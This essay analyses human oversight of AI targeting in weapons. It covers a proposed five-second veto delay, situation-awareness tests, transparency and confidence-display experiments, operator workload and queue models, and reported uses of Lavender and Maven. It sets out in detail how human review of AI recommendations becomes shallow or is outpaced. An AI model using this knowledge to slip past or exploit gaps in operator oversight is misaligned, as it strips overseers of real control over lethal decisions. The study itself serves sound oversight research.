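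It is also unclear whether the weapon may fire without approval once the five seconds are over. ARI describes its rule as a "human in the loop" delay and wants human approval to be the default. An operator in the loop can already take longer than five seconds, so the minimum would only prevent faster approvals. An operator on the loop would have five seconds to veto the attack, and it would go ahead if they needed six.

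### Does the evidence support five seconds?

ARI derives its five-second figure from three other numbers. It argues that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal situation awareness, and that their understanding improves until about seven seconds and then levels off. It bases both claims on research on drivers, citing Lu and colleagues. The essay also uses a study of combat identification to set an upper limit of ten seconds, beyond which waiting has real disadvantages. The five-second figure falls between three and seven seconds and is well below the ten-second limit.

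The seven-second figure is only partly right. In the motorway experiment, participants' judgements of the number of cars and the overall layout levelled off at seven seconds, but their judgements of position improved until twelve and those of speed were still improving at twenty. The measures that levelled off early mostly concern perception, while ARI uses the figure for comprehension. Lu, Happee and de Winter also used seven seconds as shorthand when they introduced a follow-up experiment in 2020, writing that visually distracted drivers need about that long to regain situation awareness. This summary may be good enough for car designers, but it does not show that a weapons operator gains little from having more than seven seconds.

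The three-second limit has even less evidence to support it. Participants who saw three seconds of traffic made larger errors than those who saw seven, but they placed cars in the correct lane about as well as they did after longer clips. The paper also mentions a pilot study in which seven people pressed a key once they felt ready to take over safely. The shortest time was three seconds, and twelve seconds were generally enough, so the pilot might be a reason to choose twelve. The main experiment could not single out five seconds either, because no clip was that long.

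The ten-second limit comes from a different kind of delay, in the information shown to the shooter. In *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, Bryant and Smith (2011) had people play a soldier at a checkpoint in a modified computer game, whose task was to shoot enemies and spare friendly soldiers. In the second of two experiments, 24 participants used a hand-held device that showed the positions of friendly troops. The display was in real time in some rounds and ten seconds behind in others.

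The old positions did not significantly reduce the share of enemies that participants shot, but significantly increased the share of friendly soldiers shot by mistake. Knowing about the lag made no difference. Bryant and Smith varied the age of the information but not the time people had to decide. They did not analyse response times because they could not separate the moment when someone saw a figure from the moment when they identified it. The experiment therefore cannot show that a decision window should be shorter than ten seconds.

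It does help with another part of override time, the display delay. A late picture leaves the operator less time and may also be wrong by the time it appears. In the checkpoint game, a warning about the lag did not protect people from this. The same could happen under a five-second rule if the screen freezes when the recommendation appears. A minimum wait makes sense only with a live picture, because otherwise the operator would spend the five seconds studying an old image and might not see a family enter the scene.

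ARI's last piece of evidence is a 2003 friendly-fire accident in which a Patriot crew had less than ten seconds. The group concludes from this that an operator cannot process and override a recommendation in ten seconds or less, which is hard to reconcile with a legal minimum of five. The essay concedes that the accident does not prove five seconds would have helped.

The simulator study with warnings of 2, 5 and 8 seconds is better evidence for a minimum of about this length. It suggests that 2 seconds are too few even for a simple, visible hazard and that 5 are considerably better. The take-over times are consistent with this, since the average driver begins to act within 2 to 4 seconds in an urgent case. Five seconds is thus a plausible minimum for noticing an obvious problem and reacting to it, but this evidence doesn't show that it is enough to check whether a target is the right one.

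### How far do driving results carry over to targeting?

ARI calls drivers a close civilian analogue to weapons operators and notes that research on the operators themselves is limited. The two differ most in the warning they get. In most driving studies, the car detects that it has reached its limits and alerts the driver. A weapon that mistakes a tractor for a tank does not detect its error and gives the same cue as it would for a real tank, so the operator has to discover the mistake before reacting to it.

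Driving experiments leave out most of the work of noticing that something is wrong. The hazard in a typical study is a crashed car or another obstacle that anyone would recognise on sight. Even so, in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, drivers who got no warning were 0.58 seconds slower on average than those who did. The added delay could be far longer when a system has chosen the wrong target, because the operator may see nothing unusual in the picture.

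Other differences favour the operator. A soldier on duty at a console expects to intervene, has trained for it and may only have to press a button. Drivers in the experiments often had to put down a tablet, find the wheel and the pedals, and then control a fast car. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which moving the arms back to the wheel took longer than perceiving and processing the warning. A good console could remove most of that movement time.

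The consequences of a hasty reaction also differ. A driver in doubt can usually brake, and a needless stop is often harmless, though it can endanger the cars behind. An operator in doubt about a strike on a parked lorry can abort and lose little, because the lorry will probably still be there later. An air-defence crew that wrongly stops an interceptor may let a missile through, so it has good reason to hesitate and may need more time than a driver, even if it notices the problem equally fast. An operator who first has to ask a commander for permission needs more time still.

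The driving figures are therefore a poor basis for writing a specific number of seconds into a weapons law. Their general pattern is more likely to apply to weapon crews. People begin to act before they understand the whole situation, they take longer when they have more time, and a few are far slower than the rest. A test of a weapon crew should reveal all three tendencies, using errors that the machine does not announce and the veto window that the crew will have in combat.

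### The tempo objection

Military critics can object that an American weapon that has to pause for five seconds may lose to Chinese or Russian weapons that attack at machine speed. ARI raises this objection itself and accepts that too long a delay could give an opponent the advantage. It replies that American forces already operate with delays, for instance when data reaches them late, and that fast systems such as the Navy's Aegis still leave human supervisors a few seconds to intervene. The exclusions and the waiver apply where even a few seconds is impossible.

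The point about existing delays is weak, because a force that already loses three seconds to a slow network may be less able to tolerate five more. The exclusions are a better answer, because they cover much of what worries officers about speed. For example, *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* (Cowen and Williams, 2021), an essay for a NATO-linked air power centre, discusses hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Near the ground, five times the speed of sound is about 1.7 kilometres a second, or 8.5 kilometres in five seconds. ARI would exempt defences against such a missile, because a missile in flight is an incoming munition.

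The objection is more serious for fights between platforms. Two armed ground robots meeting at a street corner, or a fast attack boat approaching a ship, are not incoming munitions, so the commander would have to use the waiver. If commanders expect such encounters everywhere, they may waive the rule for whole operations, and it would then apply mainly to slow attacks in which five seconds were available anyway. Congress would at least see this from the notices it receives. Even in slow attacks the rule would have some effect, because operators with a long queue of targets may otherwise approve each one within a second or two.

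How much a five-second minimum delays firing depends on how much of that time the weapon needs to get ready. The air-defence battery in the opening example needs 20 seconds after the alert, so the minimum adds no delay. A weapon that needs two seconds to aim would be delayed by three seconds. Only a weapon that is ready to fire at once would be delayed by the full five.

Designers can also give the operator more time without slowing the weapon, by sending the cue earlier. Cowen and Williams want automated systems to alert supervisors early when the system is compensating for a problem, instead of failing without warning. They also prefer that a person approve each step unless almost no time remains. For the diving munition, a cue at 1,000 metres instead of 300 gives the operator 14 more seconds. This works only if the software can identify its target from that distance. If it cannot, the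 early cue may mark the wrong object or change during the dive, and the operator may have to start again with a few seconds left.

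## What must the operator know about a target, and how can that be measured?

Fourteen extra seconds help an operator only if they have something to check. Suppose the console shows a symbol on a map, the label "rocket launcher" and a confidence score of 95 per cent, and that labels with this score are right 95 times out of 100. An operator who sees nothing else can do no better than approve all 100 attacks, including the 5 wrong ones. Rejecting 20 at random would stop, on average, one wrong attack and 19 correct ones. An hour for each target would not change this result.

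Scores that vary from target to target give the operator slightly more information, because low-scoring targets are more often wrong. But the software could itself reject every target that scores below a cut-off, so an operator who does only that adds nothing.

Suppose the operator also has live video, and something in it looks wrong in 4 of the 5 mistaken cases and in 5 of the 95 correct ones. When the operator sees such a sign, the chance that the target is wrong rises from 5 per cent to 4 in 9, or about 44 per cent. That is a good reason to hold fire and look further. The video helps because it can contradict the label, unlike a second symbol that the software derives from the same classification.

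Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describes a soldier in a tank whose data feed warns of civilians in front of the building she is aiming at. An enemy has forged the warning, but civilians happen to be walking past. Her belief is true, and the feed's good record justifies it. She still doesn't know that civilians are there, because she would have believed it even if the street had been empty. An operator who has only a label is in a similar position even when the label is correct, because a wrong label would have been just as convincing.

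A well-tested classifier may justify an attack, much as a pilot may rely on an altimeter without a second opinion. But the protection of civilians then depends on the tests of the software, and the operator's approval adds nothing to it. At the UN talks in 2018, in a passage that Devitt quotes, delegations noted that operators need "sufficient and reliable information" to make conscious decisions. Even a reliable label is hardly sufficient information for such a decision.

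### What a reviewer could be given

The table lists six kinds of information that a console could show, with an error that each might expose.

| Information | Error it could expose | Independent of the software's label? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data, such as unmarked video | The software has labelled a tractor as a tank | Yes |
| Age and source of the data | The lorry has left since the picture, or two reports come from one informant | Yes |
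| Reasons for the classification | The software relied on something irrelevant, such as where the lorry was parked | No |
| Signs of civilians | The target is military, but a family is standing next to it | Only if the operator or another source looks for them |
| Alternative classifications | The second most likely label is "ambulance" | No |
| What the system cannot see | Trees or a roof may hide people | Partly, if the operator can check a map |

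Reasons and alternatives come from the same software as the label, so they help most when the operator can compare them with information from another source. If the software gives "parked beside a barracks" as its reason, an operator with a good map may see that the building is a school.

Whether a source is independent also depends on the error being checked for. Video from a munition's own camera lets the operator check the munition's classification, but not whether the picture has frozen or an enemy has forged the feed. Detecting those errors requires another source, such as a second drone or a soldier near the target. Devitt gives the example of a drone that normally combines its visual classification with input from a human operator and outside intelligence. If it loses communications and has only its camera, it may have to withdraw.

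Showing operators how old the data is may not be enough, since a warning about the lag did not help people in Bryant and Smith's checkpoint game. A designer who cannot provide fresh data may have to disable the approval button until a new picture arrives.

Before a mission, operators can learn some of what the system tends to miss. Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, compared three groups, 60 people in all, in a fast surveillance task with an AI teammate. One group read documentation about the software, another practised with it, and the third got no preparation. The most valuable information concerned how the software made decisions and where it was stronger or weaker than a person. People who practised worked out much of this by watching the software, but they reported a weaker understanding of its internal processes and were more willing to take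 risks. Bowers and colleagues recommend both documentation and practice, though neither provides current information about a specific target, such as who is standing beside a lorry.

### Four ways to measure what an operator knows

Military buyers often require that a new system maintain or improve "situational awareness". But their testers have no single standard method for measuring it, Mantua (2023) reports in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), which combines 14 earlier reviews from medicine, aviation, driving and other fields, counts 38 methods.

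The best-supported method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), developed by the human factors researcher Mica Endsley. Testers freeze a simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict, blank the screens and ask questions such as where a lorry is, what it is doing and where it will be in a minute. They then compare the answers with the true state of the simulation. The method is suited to exercises because testers cannot freeze a real battle. They also have to analyse the task beforehand to find the right questions, and reviewers disagree about whether the interruptions change how people work.

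In the **Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM)**, the task keeps running and the screens stay on. The tester asks one question at a time, and the operator can put off answering until ready. The tester records the answer and how long it took. A slow answer may mean the operator doesn't know, or only that the operator is busy. Because operators can wait for a quiet moment, the test may miss the moments when they know least. In 6 of 15 studies, the questions harmed performance or added workload.

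*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) compared how often the two methods detected a difference that theory predicted, such as between a good display and a poor one. SAGAT did so in 94 per cent of the studies that used it as intended, and SPAM in 64 per cent. Endsley invented SAGAT, and the 2026 review relies heavily on this comparison.

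With the **Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART)**, operators rate their own awareness on a set of scales after the task. This takes little effort and doesn't interrupt the task, but most comparisons found no significant correlation between the ratings and how accurately people answered questions about the situation. Endsley attributes this to people rating their confidence and workload instead. People also tend to rate their awareness higher after a success, even if their awareness was poor. In one study that tested people's knowledge and asked how sure they were of each answer, SART ratings rose with confidence but fell as accuracy increased. An operator can therefore feel well informed without being so, much as participants in the motorway experiment could not judge how well they had understood the traffic.

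**Eye tracking** records where an operator looks and for how long. It can show that someone approved a strike without looking at the live video, which may be all an inspector needs to know about that approval. But an operator can look at the video without understanding it, and eye tracking doesn't detect this. It is also less reliable outside the laboratory, because the light changes, and uncomfortable for people who wear glasses.

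Even a good test of knowledge predicts decisions only weakly. In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) criticised an earlier synthesis by Endsley for selecting results by statistical significance, which makes the link between awareness and performance look stronger than it is. A later meta-analysis led by Bakdash, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, pooled 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26, which means awareness scores account for about 7 per cent of the variation in performance. The plausible range for individual results ran from −0.15 to 0.60, so in some tasks people who scored higher may have performed slightly worse. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which pooled 87 studies, calls the association moderate. An inspector should therefore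 not infer a high catch rate from good answers in a freeze test.

### Does showing the system's reasoning help?

One way to give operators more information is to show them more of what the software is doing. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed a model with three levels of this *transparency*. At the first level, the display shows the software's goals and planned actions. The second level adds the reasons for them, and the third adds the predicted outcomes.

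In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), Mercado and colleagues tested the model with people who supervised several unmanned vehicles. The software proposed a first and a second plan for each mission. Participants did eight missions at each level of transparency, and in three of the eight, outside information such as fresh intelligence or the commander's intent made the first plan wrong. With more transparency, participants performed better and trusted the software more, while their workload and response times did not increase. Transparency may have helped because participants had outside information to compare with the software's reasoning.

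Monica Tatasciore and colleagues looked separately at correct and wrong advice in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024). They gave 131 students 200 missions each. In each mission, the software recommended one of two vehicles, and the student had up to 25 seconds to accept the recommendation or pick the other vehicle. A quarter of the recommendations were wrong. In half of the missions, the display also showed how the software had calculated each vehicle's scores.

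| Result | Basic display | Display with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload, on a scale of 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust, on a scale of 1 to 5 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The fuller display left the catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that students rejected, almost unchanged. Students got more missions right with it because they accepted more of the correct recommendations. In 100 missions with 25 wrong recommendations, they would follow about 7 of the wrong ones with either display.

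The students could have found the errors by comparing the map with the software's calculation. If the software had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not in the calculation. Tatasciore and colleagues suspect that people do not always examine such displays closely enough. The fuller display is an improvement for a manufacturer that wants quick and accurate decisions overall, but it would have been almost no help to a regulator who wants operators to stop wrong attacks.

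Other results are mixed. Tatasciore and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which more transparency led people to reject fewer wrong recommendations. They also cite several studies of experts in realistic tasks, most of which found better performance with more transparency. Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi pooled ten transparency studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average.

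A recommendation may make it harder for an operator to judge the system's information. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), people choosing vehicles decided faster and more accurately with a recommendation than without one, but were worse at telling whether the system's information was accurate. A console could reduce this effect by showing the evidence before the recommendation. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, used this order when they asked 236 West Point cadets to identify a target, then gave them advice and let them reconsider. The first answer also records what a person can judge without the advice. The cadets were better than the general public at deciding when to trust the advice, so experiments on students may understate what trained crews can do.

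Leaving the choice of detail to the operator is a weaker solution. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) let people choose between a basic and a fuller display. They chose the fuller one in 41 per cent of missions, more often when a mission seemed difficult but no more often when the stakes were higher. Their accuracy did not improve. In targeting, an operator might not look more closely at a strike that seems easy but would kill many people if it were wrong, so an inspector should give little credit for live video that the operator must click to open.

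### Explanations and confidence scores

Language models can now explain a recommendation in fluent prose. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested what such explanations add. They gave 27 people visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern is missing. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation, which was either written or a heat map of the parts of the picture that had influenced the AI. Accuracy rose from 37 to 50 per cent after participants saw the AI's answer and was 49 per cent after they saw the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation.

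In a second experiment with similar puzzles, the AI was wrong in 4 cases out of 10. People who saw a written explanation corrected 16 per cent of its errors, while those who saw its probabilities for each option corrected 38 per cent. The differences between displays were not quite statistically significant. To correct an error, participants also had to find the right answer, which is harder than vetoing an attack.

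Written explanations helped much more in a third experiment, which used logic questions from the American law school admission test. People who read the explanations corrected 48 per cent of the AI's errors, compared with 28 per cent for those who saw only its answer. A reader can check a written argument against the text of the question, which may be harder to do with a written description of a picture. The explanations for the logic questions also came from a newer model, so their quality may account for part of the difference. If the type of task explains the difference, explanations could help an operator more with an intelligence report than with a blurred image of a vehicle.

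*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants. Longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A console that gives a long explanation for each target could therefore make an operator more confident when approving mistaken attacks.

Confidence scores have a different weakness. In the 2024 vehicle experiment, half of the students also saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The labels were informative, since highly confident recommendations were right 90 per cent of the time and the others 60 per cent. Students used the labels but did no better overall than those who had none. They rejected 74 per cent of the errors marked "somewhat confident" and only 64 per cent of those marked "highly confident". The labels made students less likely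 to catch the confident errors, which are where a person is needed most because the software can flag doubtful cases itself.

Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) were also slightly more confident in their own decisions when the AI displayed high certainty, while the type of explanation made no difference. Earlier research cited in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) suggests that confidence scores help people adjust their trust, but that this alone does not improve joint decisions. In a 2006 study, however, pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft were less prone to automation bias when they saw confidence scores. But low-confidence advice in that study was right only a quarter of the time, so pilots could do well by always rejecting it.

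*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found people more often rely on AI too little than too much. Independent information helps operators avoid both mistakes, because it can confirm or contradict a label on the screen.

### A measure of supervision depth

Testers could measure supervision depth with two percentages. The first is the share of decision-relevant facts that an operator can state correctly just before approving an attack. The second is the share of those correctly stated facts that the operator obtained independently of the system. If a list has *n* facts, and the operator states *k* correctly and obtained *m* of these independently, then

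knowledge share = k / n, and independence share = m / k.

In an invented exercise, the software proposes a strike on a lorry in a farmyard and labels it an ammunition carrier, but the lorry carries animal feed. Before the operator can approve the strike, the testers freeze the exercise, blank the screens and ask the operator about each of eight facts they listed in advance.

| Fact | Operator's answer | Where the operator got it |
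|---|---|---|
| The lorry's present position | Correct | Live video from another drone |
| The type of vehicle | Correct | Live video from another drone |
| Its cargo | Wrong | The software's label |
| The software's reason for the label | Correct | The software's explanation |
| The age of the report behind it | Correct | The software's explanation |
| The number of people nearby | Correct | Live video from another drone |
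| The use of the nearest building | Doesn't know | None |
| The parts of the yard that the sensor cannot see | Correct | The software's coverage map |

The operator states six of the eight facts correctly, so the knowledge share is 75 per cent. Three of those six came from the video, so the independence share is 50 per cent. A colleague without the video might copy the position and vehicle type from the software and miss only the number of people nearby. That colleague's knowledge share would be 63 per cent, but the independence share zero.

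Testers can find out whether an operator learned a fact from the software or from the video by changing that fact only in the software's output. If the software places the lorry 200 metres from where the video shows it, an operator who gives the true position must have used the video. Asking operators where they learned something is unreliable, because they may not remember. As in Devitt's tank example, the test shows whether the operator would have noticed if the software had been wrong. Testers need many such freezes, because each one yields only eight answers, and the timing must be unpredictable, because a warning would prompt the operator to study the list.

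An independence share of 100 per cent usually cannot be reached, because only the software can supply the reasons for its output. The required share should therefore depend on what is on the list. Testers should finalize the list before they see the console. Otherwise, a manufacturer could fill the list with facts that its display shows well.

Both percentages also count every fact equally. In the example, the operator knows three-quarters of the facts but is wrong about the cargo, which is the only reason for attacking the lorry. Testers could mark a few facts as essential and fail any approval by an operator who didn't know them all, but they would still miss any essential fact left off the list.

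A high score doesn't show that the operator will use the knowledge. An operator may correctly report four people in the yard and still approve the strike, either out of trust in the software or after judging that the law allows it. Testers therefore also need to measure catch rates.

The two percentages also cover only what the operator can see and check, while supervision depth includes the power to change an attack. Testers have to examine that power separately, by checking whether the operator can delay the strike, move the aim point or choose a smaller weapon. An operator who can only approve or reject may know that the family will leave the farmyard within the hour but be unable to delay the strike until they have gone.

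## How many targets can one person review?

An operator who has live video and the power to delay a strike still needs time to use them, and every other target waiting for review takes up some of that time. The average time per target overstates what the operator has, because targets arrive in bunches and an operator may overlook one while dealing with another. Engineers estimate the effect using either fan-out, which suits an operator who supervises several drones or missiles for a long time, or a queue model, which suits one who reviews a stream of proposed targets and deals with each one once.

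### Fan-out

Robotics researchers use *fan-out* to estimate how many robots one person can control. Suppose a drone needs 60 seconds of the operator's attention, perhaps for a new route, and then flies acceptably by itself for 240 seconds. The 60 seconds are its *interaction time* (IT) and the 240 seconds its *neglect time* (NT). Each drone repeats this cycle every 300 seconds, and an operator who is never idle can fit five interactions of 60 seconds into a cycle. Therefore

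fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1,

which gives 240 / 60 + 1 = 5 drones.

This assumes that the operator turns to each drone the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected the formula for drones that have to wait. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. The waiting time (WT) from both causes goes into the denominator:

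fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

If each drone in the example waits 60 seconds, fan-out falls from 5 to 3 (240 / 120 + 1). Even the corrected figure is an upper limit, not a prediction of how many drones a person will manage well.

To measure these waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones that attacked air defences. Most of the participants were military officers or officer cadets. Each did two 30-minute sessions, a quieter one with 7 events that forced a change of plan and a busier one with 13. The researchers compared four versions of the planning display, with three people on each. In the most automated version, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

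Drones waited an average of 35 seconds because the operator was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds because the operator had not noticed a problem. The researchers counted a problem as unnoticed only if the operator was doing nothing else at the time, so these operators had time to help. Including the waits lowered the researchers' capacity estimates for the busier session by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the display. These percentages are rough because so few people used each display.

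The smallest drop, 36 per cent, was in the version with the 30-second veto. In a fuller report on the experiment, *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) found that this version had the best results on several measures. But its drones destroyed more friendly targets by mistake, which is a reason not to prefer it for weapons. The worst overall performance came from a display that warned operators of busy periods ahead and suggested ways to avoid them. Operators spent so long trying to perfect the schedule that they lost track of the drones.

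Fan-out also rises the longer a machine can go without help, so a weapon that operates without any help has an infinite fan-out. That would include a drone that keeps attacking after jamming cuts its radio link, as some do in Ukraine. A manufacturer can also raise the figure by letting performance fall further before the operator has to step in. Fan-out is useful for planning how many operators a force needs, but a high value is not evidence of control.

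### How busy is too busy?

An experiment by Cummings and Guerlain, which Cummings and Mitchell cite, tested how many missiles a person can supervise in flight. Forty-two US Navy personnel each had 8, 12 or 16 missiles to redirect to urgent targets while doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, their situation awareness and results on three objective performance measures were significantly worse. Air traffic controllers show a similar decline with 17 aircraft, compared with 10 or 11.

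The numbers of missiles and aircraft that one person can supervise are similar, but they don't apply to every kind of supervision. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, one experienced operator could efficiently monitor the technical health of up to 15 drones. Health monitoring is only part of the job, so the researchers then had to run a separate study on missions and cameras. In other simulations, the number of aircraft one person could control ranged from 1 to 12.

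The missile experiment also produced a measure that may apply better to target review, because it counts time instead of vehicles. Performance fell significantly once operators were busy for more than about 70 per cent of the time. An operator who needs 45 seconds to review a target could review 56 targets in 70 per cent of an hour. A regulator could use 70 per cent as a first warning level, although the figure comes from redirecting missiles and may not be exactly right for checking whether a lorry is a military target.

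### A queue of targets

A queue model helps show why operators need spare time. Engineers describe supervision as a flow of tasks through a system, as in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*. In an invented example, software proposes targets to one operator, who takes an average of 45 seconds to review each. Working without a pause, the operator could review 80 an hour. If 60 an hour arrive, the operator is busy 60 / 80 = 75 per cent of the time and has 15 free minutes in every hour.

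Targets still have to wait, because they do not arrive at regular intervals. If three arrive within a few seconds, the third waits for the other two, and the operator cannot use the free minutes from earlier in the hour to catch up. In the simplest queue model,

mean wait = review time × busy share / (1 − busy share).

At 60 targets an hour, this is 45 × 0.75 / 0.25 = 135 seconds. The table gives the results for other rates.

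| Targets an hour | Operator busy | Mean wait before review | Targets that wait more than 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 45 seconds | 36% |
| 56 | 70% | 105 seconds | 57% |
| 60 | 75% | 135 seconds | 63% |
| 72 | 90% | 405 seconds | 84% |

When the rate rises by a fifth, from 60 to 72 targets an hour, the mean wait triples. A force that tests its operators on an average day may therefore get no warning of how far they will fall behind on a slightly busier one.

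The model assumes one operator who takes targets in order of arrival, never rests and works at the same speed however long the queue is. Targets arrive independently of one another at a constant average rate, and the queue has been running for some time. Review times follow an exponential distribution, so many are short and a few are very long. If every review took exactly 45 seconds, the mean wait at 60 targets an hour would halve to about 68 seconds. If targets came in larger bunches, as in a missile raid, the mean wait would be longer.

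The assumption of constant speed is probably the least realistic. Drivers in the take-over experiments acted faster when they had less time, and an operator facing a growing queue may do the same. Shorter reviews would keep the queue short, so an inspector who looks only at its length might conclude that the operator is coping.

A backlog merely delays attacks if a human is in the loop, but a system with a human on the loop keeps attacking while the operator is busy with earlier targets. The last column of the table shows the share of veto windows that would close before the operator began a review, assuming a 30-second window for each target. At 60 targets an hour, that share is up to 63 per cent.

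This figure is an upper bound because the simple model keeps every target in the queue until the operator has reviewed it. A real operator can skip targets that the system has already attacked, which shortens the wait for the others. If the operator skips those targets but finishes every review they start, about 30 per cent of windows close before review begins.

The operator could also break off any review that is unfinished when the target's window closes. Every target would then get at least a glance, because the previous target's window always closes before its own. But some glances would last only a second or two, and the operator would complete the review in time for only about 42 per cent of targets. Testers should therefore count the reviews that operators complete before the window closes, not those they begin.

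A second operator would greatly reduce the time targets wait for review. At 60 targets an hour, the mean wait in the simple model would fall from 135 seconds to about 7, and the share of targets that wait more than 30 seconds would fall from 63 to 9 per cent. But the average review would still take longer than the window. Even with no queue, an operator would finish only 49 per cent of reviews within 30 seconds.

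The difference between the two kinds of supervision may soon matter more in the United States. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, which now envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The document says that people currently initiate actions, and it warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

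### Lavender and the 20-second review

The best-known figure for review time in a real war comes from Gaza. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published an account of Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly marked people as suspected militants. One of their six unnamed sources, all Israeli intelligence officers, said he spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving it and reviewed dozens a day. According to the article, the main check was whether the person was a man.

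The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, and said that its analysts must examine each target independently. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists Lavender among the AI decision support systems that Israel has adopted, drawing on work by journalists and researchers.

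At 20 seconds each, even 90 names a day would take only half an hour. If the officer's account is accurate, the number of names alone does not explain why he spent so little time on each. He may have had other duties, the names may have come in bursts, or he may have seen no reason to look longer.

A low presentation rate does not guarantee a longer look, since a reviewer who gets three names a day can still approve each in 20 seconds. A low workload may even make review worse, since Cummings and Mitchell note that boredom and complacency can reduce situation awareness. In their experiment, the longest waits came from operators who were not busy. An inspector who finds a low rate has ruled out one cause of careless review but still has to find out how long the reviewers looked at each target.

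The two accounts of Lavender may be partly compatible. An army can order its analysts to examine every target independently while some of them just click "approve". Logs could help settle the question by showing when an officer opened each file, which sources he consulted and when he approved the target, but neither side has published any. A twenty-second review would also mean something different if another analyst had already spent days on the same person.

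### Maven and the work of 2,000 people

The Maven Smart System is the American armed forces' main software for this kind of work. Palantir, a data company, builds it from many intelligence feeds and AI models. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the models find possible targets in satellite images or drone video and put a yellow box around them. Analysts check the labels. In the same program, a user can then pick a target, compare the aircraft or other weapons available to strike it, and order the strike.

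In *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Probasco (2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven in a series of exercises. The corps's targeting cell, with about 20 people, matched the performance of the American cell in the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. Army leaders hope that firing units will use Maven to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, each of which selects or dismisses a target.

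The 1,000 decisions are a goal. Nobody measured that rate in the 20-person cell, and the firing units meant to reach it may have more people. It is still useful to work out what the rate would require of a 20-person cell.

| Who decides | Decisions per person and hour | Time per decision without a pause |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 people, one for each decision | 50 | 72 seconds |
| All 20 people, two for each decision | 100 | 36 seconds |
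| Five authorised people, one for each decision | 200 | 18 seconds |

If the 20 people worked for only 70 per cent of the time, to stay below the level at which the missile supervisors' performance fell, the 72 seconds would fall to about 50. A targeting cell also has other work, such as assigning weapons and assessing damage.

Supporters of Maven can answer that most of the 2,000 people were not judging targets. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the programme, told an interviewer in March 2026 that before such software, people spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and about 3 per cent analysing it. If so, a hundredfold cut in staff need not reduce the amount of analysis by as much.

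The figures do not quite support the conclusion that nothing was lost, because they suggest that people now spend at least two-thirds less time on analysis for the same output. If the 2,000 people in the 2003 cell spent 3 per cent of their time on analysis, they did as much of it as 60 full-time analysts. A cell of 20 can do the work of at most 20 analysts, even if the software gathers all the data. Cukor's percentages are a rough recollection, not a time study. Maven also now does part of the analysis itself, but analysis is the stage at which a person could notice that the software is wrong.

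CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without sacrificing analytical rigour or the quality of judgement. The productivity figures cannot establish this because they cover people and output but not errors. Testers could check it in an exercise by giving the same wrong targets to a small cell with Maven and a large cell without it, then comparing the share each cell caught.

The American rules on autonomous weapons also largely do not cover software like Maven. A House committee's defence bill for 2027 would extend the rules to AI that supports target development or recommends attacks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

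### Target volume in the Iran war

The United States used Maven on a large scale when it and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. That is an average of about 42 an hour for the whole force.

This is a strike rate, not a target presentation rate. Planners had prepared target lists before the war, so much of the review took place earlier, over a period the Pentagon has not disclosed. It also hasn't published how many people reviewed the targets or how many proposals they rejected. Without the number of reviewers, we can't tell how heavy each person's workload was, because forty-two targets an hour could be unmanageable for one reviewer but light work for a staff of fifty.

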